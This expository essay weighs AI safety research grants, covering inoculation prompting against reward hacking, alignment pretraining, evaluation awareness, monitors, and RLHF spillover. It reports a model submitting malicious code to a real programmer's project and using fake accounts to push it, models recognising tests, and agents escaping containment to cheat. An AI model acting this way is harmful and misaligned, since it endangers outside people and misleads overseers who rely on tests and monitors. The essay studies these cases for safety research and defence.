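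Others think that rules of thumb are enough. Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, would prefer simple, robust arguments to complicated ones. An argument with many steps does have many chances to go wrong, but a simple argument can leave out small effects that add up. Suppose a grant does 2 points of good directly and has a hundred indirect effects, each with a 2.4 percent chance of adding 10 points and a 2.6 percent chance of subtracting 10. Each effect seems hardly worth considering, but together they subtract 2 points on average, which cancels the direct benefit. DiGiovanni answers this kind of proposal by arguing that a heuristic gives an impartial reason only if one has grounds to think it tracks the total effect. In this example, a preference for simple arguments would not track it.

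*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares this argument to radical scepticism about the external world, and warns against accepting a burden of proof that would leave us with almost no beliefs. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because people can see and touch a table, but nobody can perceive the total consequences of a grant. They can only judge those consequences by weighing up the parts.

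The maximality rule itself may be the weakest point. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, points out that one dissenting probability can veto any comparison. If the funder's range for the chance of hiding runs from 0.1 to 0.24, the grant is worth between +6 and +0.4 and is better than nothing. If the range runs to 0.26, the lower end falls to −0.4, and the two options become incomparable. Vinding prefers a scale. For a range that includes zero, one simple version is:

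degree of support = midpoint of the range / half its width

With chances from 0.1 to 0.26, the midpoint is 2.8 and half the width is 3.2, so the support for the grant is 0.875 out of 1. The support falls to 0.5 with chances from 0.1 to 0.3, and to zero with chances from 0.1 to 0.4.

This fits how people talk about strong and weak cases, but it makes a lot depend on the ends of the range, which are usually the vaguest part. Clifton also noted that a ranking by midpoints can reverse when the same background consequences are added to both options, which is awkward for a measure of which option is better. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can tell which end of the range is further from zero when the whole future is at stake. But for a narrower decision, the funder may well know that the plausible gains are much larger than the plausible losses, and it would be odd to ignore this because a small part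 of the range is below zero.

### What survives a range of probabilities

Some choices, such as getting free information before deciding, remain better across the whole range. If the funder can first learn for free whether the model is hiding its misbehaviour, the funder will make the grant only when the method works. The expected net benefit is then 10(1 − p), compared with 10 − 40p for making the grant now.

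| Chance of hiding | Fund now | Decline | Learn first, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.40 | −6 | 0 | 6 |

Learning first does best in every row, so even someone who strictly follows the maximality rule should prefer it. Its smallest margin is 3 points, in the top row, so the funder can give up as much as 3 points to get the answer without settling on a probability.

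An imperfect test can also be good enough. The earlier test that catches 80 percent of hiding models yields 9 − 15p. This is better than funding now if p is above 0.04 and better than declining if p is below 0.6, so it beats both throughout the funder's range. But the funder must also be sure of the test's catch rate. If the test might catch as few as 12 percent of hiding models, acting on its results could be worse than funding now at p = 0.1 and worse than declining at p = 0.4.

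Research can also have side effects, such as capability spillover. Suppose these could be worth between −5 and +5 points. At p = 0.1, learning first could then be worth as little as 4 points, less than the 6 from funding immediately. Learning first is no longer better under every assumption, so the maximality rule doesn't rule out either option.

Unlisted factors are central to a dispute about whether cluelessness undermines even the search for knowledge. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* argues that it is hard to believe nobody could justify basic learning. Vinding adds that learning is useful partly because it lets people act on considerations they have not yet discovered, so unawareness should count in favour of learning. DiGiovanni replies that any real research project also has other effects, which may well matter more than the learning. Even saving money for later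 might lead others to do the same and leave urgent work unfunded.

DiGiovanni's reply is hard to rule out if the goal is to improve the entire future, but it is much weaker for a foundation that wants to know whether one training method works. A small, private test of an existing model that might prevent 30 points of harm is unlikely to cause 3. The funder should still estimate the side effects, because a large public research programme could have larger ones.

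### Acting without a verdict

Hedging can help if two projects depend on the same unknown fact in opposite ways. Suppose one project would make AI companies easier to coordinate. It might do 10 points of good if loss of control of AI is the greater danger, but 8 points of harm if abuse of power is. Another project, which would spread power more widely, might do 8 points of harm in the first case and 10 points of good in the second. If the chance that loss of control is the greater danger could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, each project's expected value could be anywhere from −6.2 to +8.2 points. Splitting the money equally between them does 1 point of good whichever danger is greater.

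Elliott Thornley won the essay competition with a version of this idea, which Clifton describes in an account published by Aldred and Tremlett. Thornley's entry considers options that are not the best under any probability in the set. If a safe project that always yields 0.5 points is also available, neither risky project beats it under every probability, so the maximality rule favours neither over it. But the mixture always yields 1 point, so choosing the safe project is a mistake. Thornley used this to argue that some impartial preferences are justified after all, and recommended choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one probability in the set. Clifton found that recommendation unconvincing, since such an option may be terrible under another probability.

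The mixture works only if its effects scale with the money and the payoffs are roughly as stated. If each project did as much harm as good, the two halves would cancel out and the funder would get no net benefit. The mixture also does not protect against an unlisted factor that damages both projects, such as a regulator who loses patience with the whole field.

Keeping options open has the same weakness as learning first, because a decision to wait also affects what other people do.

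Another response is *bracketing*, which means basing the decision only on the effects one can judge. If a grant would clearly save a few lives soon, but its effect on everyone else could be hugely good or hugely bad, bracketing favours making the grant, whereas the maximality rule favours neither option. DiGiovanni notes that someone who accepts bracketing should arguably put nearer-term causes first.

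It is hard to decide what to set aside. Another of the prizewinning essays defends a version in which one asks whether the action is better or worse for each person, and ignores everyone for whom there is no answer. But malaria nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, even considered one at a time, and it remains unclear how those verdicts balance. If one groups people by century instead, different effects may drop out and the answer may change. The foundation's board chose a simpler approach, counting only deaths before 2040. That gives it a question it can answer, as long as it doesn't present the answer as a verdict on the whole future.

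As DiGiovanni says, the argument does not affect other moral reasons, such as those for avoiding dishonesty and having compassion. A researcher who finds that a safety test does not work should tell the people relying on it, without first calculating how the news will affect the distant future. Reasons of this kind rule out some options, but they will seldom settle which of two honest research teams a funder should support.

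At least one person has changed jobs over these doubts. Clifton led the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton described becoming increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce such risks, and therefore no longer being the right person to lead the organisation. A later review by the organisation dates the change to January 2025.

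Clifton stayed on part-time and took a second part-time role leading animal welfare grants at the funder Polaris Ventures, while admitting that cluelessness might undermine that work too. Polaris had not adopted the argument. It was making some small animal welfare grants as a hedge between different views of what matters.

The other researchers on the Center's conceptual team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view. They had worked on the question together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. The board and the rest of the staff had heard the same arguments but were not persuaded. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, wrote that they took the arguments seriously, that they were probably unaware of many important considerations, and that the work should continue.

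## Training methods whose effect may reverse

Researchers can often measure whether a training method makes a model behave better. They train two copies of a model in the same way, apply the method to only one, keeping the other as a control, and give both the same tests. For some methods, the results have contradicted the obvious guess about whether the method helps or harms. For others, the results look good, but it is unclear whether the model has improved or has only learned to recognize tests.

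### Telling a model that it may cheat

Models learn partly from tasks that a computer marks, and the marking can have flaws. *Reward hacking* means exploiting such a flaw to get credit without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that prints the single answer the marker checks for but fails on any other input.

Learning to cheat in this way may also cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves widely, for instance by promoting hostile views about humans. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as showing that this can happen in realistic training.

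The obvious remedy is to fix the marking or remove the bad examples, but this can be expensive. *Inoculation prompting* keeps the bad examples and adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, which the developer removes after training. Most people would expect this to backfire, because giving a model permission to cheat should teach it to cheat.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen-2-7B, a small open model. They trained it on programming problems in which every sample answer cheated by hard-coding the result. They trained some copies on the problems alone and others with an added instruction to write code that would pass only the given test. When tested without the instruction, the copies trained with it cheated less and solved more problems than the others. With two of the four instructions, the model was even better than before training.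 Unrelated instructions did much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt after training.

In a second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied how far misbehaviour spreads. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three narrow sets of examples: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. When they added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. The narrow habits remained, so a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

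The intuition goes wrong because it compares a model that has permission to cheat with a model that is never shown cheating. In these experiments, both copies are shown the same cheating, and only one is given a reason for it. Tan and colleagues suggest that an unexplained bad answer pushes the model to change its behaviour everywhere, whereas a requested bad answer is less surprising and leaves less to learn.

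Researchers tested this explanation by teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it. An instruction that closely resembled a working one but did not mention the bad behaviour had no effect.

Whether the training instruction helps or harms still depends on its wording. Wichers and colleagues trained another small model on arithmetic problems in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling the model during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this habit. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Most instructions to praise the user left the habit as strong as before or made it stronger.

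A developer can screen out many of the poor instructions before training by testing them on the untrained model. The instructions that most reliably draw out the bad behaviour in that test tend to work best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined. In the fifth, none of the instructions drew out any cheating, so the check was useless. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes several more set-ups in which the instructions often failed to draw out the behaviour, possibly because the model refused harmful requests.

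Wichers and colleagues tested only training in which a model copies sample answers. Reward hacking mostly arises in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. Results from training on sample answers are some evidence about reinforcement learning, but a company should not assume that an intervention's effect will be in the same direction in both.

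The main problem researchers found in 2026 is that the bad behaviour may remain after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues showed that an inoculated model can pass standard tests and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training, as *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) recounts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured this for a related method that developers apply earlier in training. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, but rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for quarantine, which was the idea used in training.

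These scores are enough to work out a threshold if one also knows how the model would have behaved without the method. Suppose it would have scored 0.33 with any prompt. The method then improves the score by 0.12 in ordinary use and worsens it by up to 0.18 when a reminder is present. If s is the share of use that contains such a reminder, the method breaks even when:

0.12(1 − s) = 0.18s
s = 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4

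The method helps if fewer than 40 percent of prompts contain a reminder, assuming misbehaviour does equal harm everywhere. That threshold may be too high, because coding agents often work in sandboxes with access to files and tools, and could do more damage there than in a chat. If misbehaviour does three times as much harm where the reminders occur, the threshold drops to about 18 percent.

The next study to fund should therefore count how often real users' prompts contain reminders. A developer already has the prompts, but reminders are hard to recognise because their wording can be quite different from the training instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity* found that comparing the model's internal activity was better than comparing the text at predicting which prompts would bring the behaviour back. A developer could use this measure to pick out the most suspicious prompts, run them in a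 closed test, and see whether s is close to 18 percent. If it is 2 percent, the dispute about relative harm hardly matters.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested an alternative method, replacing the written instruction with a label that the model learns during training and that no user could type. On the programming task, two of three models hard-coded answers far less often under the training cue than with ordinary inoculation. But the new method did worse on two other tasks, including the one about agreeing with wrong answers, so it isn't yet a general replacement.

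### Stories about good and bad AI

During *pretraining*, before a model learns to follow instructions, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Some of this text is about AI, including novels about murderous computers and technical papers on how models deceive their developers. If a model learns from this text how AI systems behave, and then behaves that way itself, warnings about dangerous AI could help make the model dangerous.

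Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is small by current standards. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most text that mentioned AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, that described AI systems in difficult situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

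The models then answered two sets of questions. Each question offered a safe action and a tempting unsafe one, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set but not the second.

| What the model read about AI | Unsafe choices, situations in the documents | Unsafe choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
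| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories about good AI had a much larger effect than those about bad AI, and their effect extended to situations the stories did not cover. The stories about bad AI had a small effect, limited to the situations they covered. This may be partly because the ordinary text already contained many portrayals of bad AI, though the experiment cannot confirm that.

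Commercial models go through more training after this stage to make them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same later training. Given a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text then made the unsafe choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good stories. The advantage shrank from 36 percentage points to 25.

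The effect of the bad stories reversed after the later training. The model that had read them now made fewer unsafe choices than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But whether the stories helped or harmed also depended on when the model read them. When the researchers added bad stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the resulting models stayed worse even after the later training.

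The evidence is encouraging for developers considering whether to add good stories. Adding them only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After the later training, the rates of unsafe choices were 15.2 percent and 13.2 percent, respectively. Adding the stories also lowered average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning by 2 to 4 points, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. Each version of the model came from a single training run, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

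Someone who wants to publish an account of a misbehaving model has a different decision. Suppose the account is 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read) and a thousand copies of it end up in the training text. That is 10 million tokens. The bad stories came to about 5.5 billion and raised unsafe choices by 6 points before the later training. If the effect is proportional to the amount of text, the account raises them by:

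6 × 10 million / 5,500 million ≈ 0.011 points

This is about one answer in 9,000. Publishing does more good than harm if it leads developers to reduce unsafe choices by more than that, for instance by fixing the fault it describes. The assumption of proportionality could easily be wrong, since text that arrives late in training had a larger effect. But even if the true effect is a hundred times as large, publishing would only have to reduce unsafe choices by about 1.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

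Removing most text about AI had a larger effect, of 14 points on the first set of questions. The filter removed about 9 percent of all the training text, including neutral and favourable material, so nobody knows how much of the 14 points came from removing warnings, let alone research papers. The result therefore doesn't show that the world would be better off with less writing about dangerous AI. A developer who is worried about such text can leave it out of the training data without asking anyone to stop publishing it.

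The experiment suggests a way to write these accounts. Many of the good stories described a system that considered the unsafe action, rejected it and explained why. Similarly, an author reporting that a model deceived its users could also describe what a well-behaved model would have done in the same situation. This takes almost no extra work and keeps the warning that people need. Tice and colleagues think that some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor models' reasoning, may be worth filtering out of training text anyway.

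The most useful next study would vary the amount of bad text, from the tiny share that safety research probably makes up to the 1 percent in the experiment. Training one of these models from scratch took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. But researchers can continue training a finished model on a billion tokens, about a five-hundredth of the original amount, so they could test many levels of bad text with several runs of each. They should then train the models with reinforcement learning and give them tasks to carry out, because the original experiment included neither. If the harm disappears after that training, or stays below a tenth of a point at realistic levels, an author can ignore it.

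### Training against covert misbehaviour

Developers also train models not to break rules secretly. They usually test the model afterwards, hoping to see less misbehaviour, but it might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Investigating models for misalignment* discusses this problem, known as *evaluation awareness*. It was published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

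In July 2026 the institute saw an unplanned case of covert misbehaviour. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise inside a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In the worst run, the model failed to solve the exercise by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to the project of a real programmer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It also made fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Planting harmful code in software that other people rely on is called a *supply-chain attack*. The institute found no real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

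The institute then replayed the incident with simulated websites, so that nobody could get hurt (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers took the model's own summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 statements indicating that the programmer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. With all 16 statements added, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

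With enough of the added statements, the model usually answered correctly, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked at the same rate. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. This is a reason to be careful with the results on alignment pretraining, which came entirely from models' answers to questions about what they would do.

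Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
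| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the apparent improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute says it cannot confidently credit the training, because the newer models might be better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

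### How much of the fall could test recognition explain?

Suppose a share r of the fall comes from test recognition and would vanish in real use. The attack rate fell from 60 percent to 0.3 percent, or by 59.7 points, so the newer model's rate in real use would be:

0.3 + 59.7r

If r is 0.5, this is about 30 percent, which is far above the rate measured in the test but still half the old rate. For any r below 1, the newer model attacks less often than the old one. So test recognition can shrink the benefit, but it can cause net harm only if false assurance from the good test result leads the company to drop a precaution.

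Suppose the company has a monitor that stops 90 percent of attacks. It would keep the monitor running on the old model, so 6 attacks would get through in every 100 tasks. It sees that the newer model almost never attacks in tests and switches the monitor off. The two situations are equally bad when:

0.3 + 59.7r = 6
r = 5.7 / 59.7 ≈ 0.095

If more than about 9.5 percent of the fall comes from test recognition, the company and everyone else would have been better off with the old model and the monitor. A better monitor lowers this threshold, because switching it off gives up more protection.

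| Attacks the monitor stops | Share of the fall that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The calculation assumes that Mythos 5 would attack as often in real use as in the test, which is plausible for similar tasks because it seldom mentioned a test. It also assumes that all attacks do equal harm, that the company gives both models the same work, and that the monitor stops both models' attacks equally well. The 60 percent figure comes from hard hacking exercises with safeguards off, so it would greatly overstate the danger in ordinary use. If both models attack a hundred times less often in ordinary use, the thresholds stay the same, but much less harm is at stake.

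The company can avoid the problem by leaving the monitor on. The new model then does less harm than the old one at any r below 1. If the monitor costs little to run, leaving it on is better than arguing about r.

### Measuring the effect of test recognition

A simple way to estimate r is to look only at the runs in which the model didn't mention a test. For example, Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of 300 runs. If it had mentioned a test in 240 of them, and the attack had been among the other 60, its attack rate in those runs would be 1.7 percent. That is still far below 60 percent, and would suggest that most of the fall was real.

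This method relies on the model writing down what affects its behaviour, which it may not always do. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time, but it had raised that possibility unprompted in 2 percent of runs. The question may have given it the idea, but the gap is wide enough that a company shouldn't treat a model's failure to mention a test as proof that it hadn't recognised one.

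There is also evidence that the 0.3 percent depends on the kind of test. The institute replayed the original incident by giving each model a job in which the attack was already under way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack, although they hardly ever attacked in the 100 other exercises. Training a model not to start an attack may be easier than training it to abandon one. Anthropic had found much the same in September 2026, when it simulated a similar incident. The two newer models did harm substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates Anthropic considered concerning.

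Recognising that an environment is simulated differs from recognising a test of alignment, and it can bias results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might attack less often if it thought that real people were involved, in which case its 32 percent attack rate overstates the danger. Even so, the attacks broke the rules of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 wrote that about a real person.

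The next study to fund would repeat the exercises in a form that models cannot easily distinguish from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up whose runs models could not reliably tell apart from real use. Researchers could run the same tasks in plain and realistic versions, both sealed off from the internet, and see whether the attack rate rises as models become less able to recognise the exercise.

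For the company with the monitor that stops 90 percent of attacks, the study only has to show whether the newer model's true rate is above or below 6 percent. This does not take many runs. If the true rate were 6 percent, the chance of seeing no attacks in 50 independent runs would be:

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

Fifty clean runs would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower. If the monitor stops 99 percent of attacks, the threshold is 0.6 percent, and the company would need about 500 clean runs for equally strong evidence. It might then decide that the study isn't worth running and keep the monitor. The runs should also use many different tasks, including some in which an attack has already begun, since 50 runs of the same easy task would be little evidence about other tasks.

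### What these results leave open about stronger models

Most experiments on inoculation, and all those on alignment pretraining, used models far weaker than the best ones of 2026. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the effects of pretraining grow with model size and the amount of text. If so, both the benefit of good stories and the damage from bad ones might be greater in a larger model. Larger models also go through much more training after pretraining, which could strengthen either effect or remove it.

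The institute did test some of the strongest models available, and its results suggest another reason for caution. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Such a model will probably attack more often once it can get past the obstacle. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because Opus 5.5 mostly held back on the grounds that an attack would be harmful or against the rules.

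Among the OpenAI models, attacks became more common as the models grew more capable, rising from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But this pattern does not hold generally. Mythos 5.1 attacked far less than Mythos 5. In a separate analysis of cheating on hacking tests, UK AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training have a large influence. A funder therefore cannot predict how the next model will behave by extrapolating from the last three.

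The tests may also become less informative. In fewer than 10 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89 percent for GPT-6 Astra. If this trend continues, a company may be able to show that a training method works on today's models but not be able to show that it works on the models it most needs to control. A grant for a new training method could therefore require the developer to repeat the comparison on each new model and keep its existing safeguards until the results are in. The grant could also pay for more realistic tests, since the comparison will be of little use if every copy of the model recognises that it is being tested.

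## Safety research that may also speed up AI

Whether the harm from speeding up AI outweighs a safety project's benefits depends on what companies, investors and rival researchers do with the work. Researchers can't test this the way they test a change to a model, by training two copies and comparing them, because they can't observe the AI industry both with and without the project's results. The best evidence usually comes from what happened after similar work in the past, and people interpret that evidence very differently.

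### A break-even model for lost time

Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a research project would cut that risk by one hundredth, to 9.9 percent. The gain is 0.1 percentage points. The project also makes models more useful, so companies earn more, invest more and reach dangerous AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. If each lost month adds 0.05 points to the risk, the project breaks even when it brings dangerous AI forward by m months, where:

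0.05m = 0.01 × 10
m = 2

If it brings dangerous AI forward by more than two months, it does harm.

As in Gan's model of how a company divides its computing power, the size of the risk may not matter here. The 0.05 points added by a lost month are a two-hundredth of the 10 percent risk. If a lost month always raises the risk by that proportion, someone who puts the risk at 50 percent expects to gain 0.5 points from the project and lose 0.25 points for each month lost, so they also break even at two months.

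The harm from speeding up AI depends on how much sooner dangerous AI arrives, which may be far less than how much sooner a product does. A chatbot released a year early may bring dangerous AI forward by only a few weeks if a rival would soon have released something similar.

The value of an extra month of preparation is the least certain input. People who argue about dates can cite investment figures and user numbers, but nobody has a comparable record of what a month of preparation achieves. If a month lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, a year's delay would lower it from 10 percent to 9.4 percent. Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower the risk to 7 percent values a month at 0.25 points, and on that estimate the project does harm if it brings AI forward by more than about 12 days. Someone who expects companies to waste the year would give the delay no value and could ignore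 spillover.

To narrow this range, a funder could record how long developers took to fix each safety fault they have described publicly, and how many of those faults returned in the next model. It could also ask experts how large the risk would be if dangerous AI arrived when they expect it, and if it arrived a year later. The difference between the two answers is their estimate of the value of a year's delay.

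### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A model that has only learned to predict text makes an unreliable assistant. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano did much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, as a step towards aligning stronger systems. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Some people in AI safety concluded that their field had helped set off a commercial AI race.

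In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with it. He thought people could study the harder problems much better once they had a basic version and could watch it fail. More ambitious schemes also use the same components. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them.

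He gave several reasons to think that the spillover was small. RLHF added little to companies' income at the time, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and somebody else would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. He also argued that holding it back could make later progress more abrupt, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest in a rush. In a footnote he added much later, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

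Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT caught on because it was easy to use and few people had realised how good such models had become. Their views were closer than they first seemed, because Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, which made $10 billion an increase of only 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted this, and both then estimated the effect in weeks.

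| Estimate | Powerful AI comes sooner by | Added risk at 0.05 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work | A few days (say 4) | 0.007 points |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.01 to 0.05 points |
| Habryka, for the release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.09 to 0.18 points |

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. After the UBS figure came out, he raised his estimate of that effect by 50 percent. If the increase also applies to the estimate in weeks, half of the new total is 6 to 12 weeks, or 0.07 to 0.14 points.

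On these figures, if RLHF research removed more than about 1.4 percent of a 10 percent risk, it did more good than harm even if it had to make up for a 12-week delay. If it removed less than about 0.07 percent of that risk, it did more harm than good even with a delay of only four days. The length of the delay determines whether the research helped or harmed only if the reduction fell between those two limits.

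The dispute is therefore mostly about how much good RLHF did. A critic who thinks that training on human approval merely teaches models to look good will put the benefit at zero or below, so even a few days of acceleration would make the work harmful. Christiano accepted that this would be a powerful objection if the whole approach could not work. But he thought the existing arguments could not justify putting the chance that a model trained this way would become deceptive, despite simple precautions, at 90 percent rather than 50 percent. The break-even model therefore shows where people disagree but doesn't change their conclusions. It also leaves out Habryka's main worry, that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race, including some he considered less careful.

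Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the research made no difference, and otherwise it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. Suppose each month by which the research came early gave safety researchers a head start worth 0.01 points and did 0.005 points of harm through lost time. The research then did 0.06 points of net good if others would have needed another 12 months, and 0.015 if they would have needed only three. As with the deception detector, replaceability does not change whether the research helps or harms overall, as long as it shrinks the good and the harm in proportion.

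Both sides can find some support in later events. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one forum member guessed, then Habryka may have been right that RLHF made ChatGPT fit to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

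Christiano conceded that the follow-up research needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF, which weakens the case that the head start was valuable.

Bengio (2026), in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Christiano had expected RLHF to produce realistic failures that researchers could study, and failures of this general kind have appeared. But they appeared in powerful systems before anybody had reliable remedies, as the critics had feared. They are weak evidence about RLHF in particular, because developers also train agents on tasks that a computer grades.

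### How the value of a month may be changing

Christiano thought that speeding up AI progress by a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were then working to reduce the risk. He expected most useful safety work to come later, when researchers had systems close to being dangerous. If early research makes every later development arrive a week sooner, the time lost comes from the period when little safety work was being done. A speed-up near the end is more harmful because it removes a week in which many people with capable models could have been working on safety.

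For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

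Progress on the main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

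Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company treated capability spillover as a reason for secrecy, saying that publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster. The result still surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

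Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the speed of progress, whether the company has observed this or expects it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review.

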